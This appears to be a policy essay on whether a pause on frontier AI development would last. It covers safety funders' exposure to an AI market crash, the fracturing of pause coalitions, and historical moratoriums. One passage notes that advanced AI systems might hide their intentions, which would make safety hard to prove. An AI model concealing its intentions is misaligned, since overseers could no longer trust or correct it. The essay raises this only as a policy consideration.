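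Austin Chen asked roughly five knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, from any cause. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude. These are only guesses. Chen also wanted to know how exposed safety funders were to such a fall, and nobody seems to have a precise answer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest funders, has followed a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

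Another person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less then. This makes sense if AI companies crash because the technology has stalled, but much less sense after a political pause, when companies would still know how to build more powerful systems and governments would be hiring people to stop them.

Donors who have already sold their shares, or put cash into a foundation, would keep that money whatever happened to AI companies. But many of the largest pledges are in shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. A 60 percent fall in the share price would reduce that to about $45 billion. That is still far more than any pause campaign has asked for, though the pledge covers charity of every kind. Pollard adds that many employees can't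 sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so if a pause came before then, they would still have nearly everything invested.

Donors outside AI and chapters funded by members' dues would offer some protection, but some outside donors would still be affected. PauseAI US, for example, has relied on a gift of bitcoin, which fell in price along with technology shares in 2022.

The pause groups have received little AI money, so they have little of it to lose. Technical and watchdog organizations could lose more. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies has come to depend on those companies' valuations, because the donors who pay for it hold their shares. A pause that lowered those valuations could shrink these organizations' budgets, while adding to their work if governments relied on them to help detect breaches.

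A crash would weaken the companies too. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, expects that executives would be distracted and short of money, and so would have trouble resisting efforts to restrict them, while journalists and the public turned on the industry. This is a good argument if the crash comes before a pause. But if the pause caused the crash, executives could blame it for lost jobs and shrunken pensions, and politicians would have a popular reason to end it.

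### Whether allies would stay

A halt to larger models would leave today's models in use. Employers could still replace workers with them, data centers would still need electricity and water, children would still talk to chatbots, and people would still use AI for fraud and deepfakes. Many of the campaigns' allies care more about these problems than about superintelligence.

Such grievances could keep a coalition active. With fewer startling new systems in the news, organizers would need to give people other reasons to come to meetings, and a layoff or a harmed child is easier to picture than a catastrophe that didn't happen. People who joined because of their jobs would still be in touch with the campaign if a company tried to get the pause lifted.

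Defending a law might also suit a mixed coalition. Leicht observes in *Press Play To Continue* that people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated power and extinction worked well together against attempts to override state AI laws, because it is easy to rally around stopping legislation. He says agreeing on what a pause should contain is much harder. But once a pause was in a permanent statute, defending it would again mean stopping legislation. If the pause had an expiry date, supporters would have to pass a new law to extend it, and their disagreements would return.

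The same grievances could split the coalition. After a win, a union might want bargaining rights over automation, and parents might want age limits. Either group could get what it wanted by giving up its support for the pause. For example, an AI company might promise a union job guarantees if the union stayed silent on a bill to repeal the pause. Accepting would serve the union's members reasonably well, so this kind of loss is hard to prevent.

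Leicht expects the trouble to begin earlier, while legislators are writing the law. His example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to impose a moratorium on building data centers. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, sympathized with the concerns behind it, while the moderate Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours. Leicht doubts that an alliance of the left and right flanks can win 60 votes in the Senate.

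If it did, Leicht thinks, people focused on catastrophic risks would be the weakest members, because every other interest has a larger lobby and more voters. They might get a pause without strict export controls, or limits on which models companies release but not on what they develop internally. Politicians would want a result before the presidential primaries, so they would take the domestic win and put off the treaty. He argues that computing power, capital and talent would then move to other countries, and that such a pause would be worse than none.

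This kind of win would be especially damaging to the campaigns. Politicians could claim to have beaten the technology companies, and many allies would have got much of what they wanted. The people who thought the treaty was essential would have to keep campaigning without them. Leicht opposes a pause for other reasons and prefers transparency rules and independent testing, but his prediction about the coalition depends on ordinary election-year politics rather than on those views. After a serious AI accident, governments might be more willing to work out the difficult parts before announcing anything.

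PauseAI expects the opposite, that an organized constituency would make a policy "durable after it passes". Da Rui and Fournes argue that a legislator who privately agrees with them can give way as soon as the industry applies pressure, unless a visible movement holds her to her position. They draw on Tilly's idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. This is a good reason to want an organized movement after a win, but it doesn't show that one would still exist. Of Tilly's four qualities, a win is most likely to reduce numbers and unity.

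These campaigns hope that a sudden event will bring in many people at once, which would make this problem worse. Many of their supporters when they won would have joined within the past few months, and would have few friends in the movement and little experience of organizing. In McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, applicants who had both such friends and such experience were more likely to take part.

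Da Rui and Fournes begin with what they consider the four strongest objections to their work: that public opinion has little influence on such decisions, that they can't build a movement in time, that it would drift or turn against AI in general, and that a pause is unachievable. The four don't include the possibility that the movement would shrink after winning. PauseAI has a partial answer to that problem, because it treats a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe. It could demand enforcement next without changing its purpose, but it would have to persuade people who had joined to stop AI that their job was now to check on regulators.

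### Whether a pause would extend itself

Some opponents of a long pause have the opposite worry, that it would be too hard to end. Nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof could wait for decades. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so developers might make a sudden leap once it ended. Officials who feared that leap would have a reason to extend the pause, and each extension would make the leap larger. People who wanted to protect jobs could support an extension even if they had never worried about catastrophe. If this is right, supporters could campaign less after a win, because caution and inertia would do much to keep the pause in place.

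Past moratoriums give mixed support to this argument. Most countries that banned human reproductive cloning have kept their bans with little need for a mass movement, but nobody was making large profits from cloning people. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and began to resume them under safety rules the following year. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and started again in 2017.

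Neither of the two most encouraging pauses led automatically to a lasting policy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and signed a partial test ban in 1963, but the moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States quickly followed. Germany's three-month nuclear power moratorium of 2011 became a permanent phase-out, but hundreds of thousands of people were protesting in the streets and there was an earlier phase-out law to return to.

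The pressure needed to sustain a pause therefore depends heavily on who has to act to end it. If the pause lapsed on a fixed date, opponents would only have to delay a vote to renew it. If it lasted until a regulator certified that development was safe, opponents would have to win that decision, and a small group of experts might be able to contest it. But the companies would then concentrate on getting the regulator to accept weaker evidence of safety, which could end the pause without a vote in Congress to repeal it.
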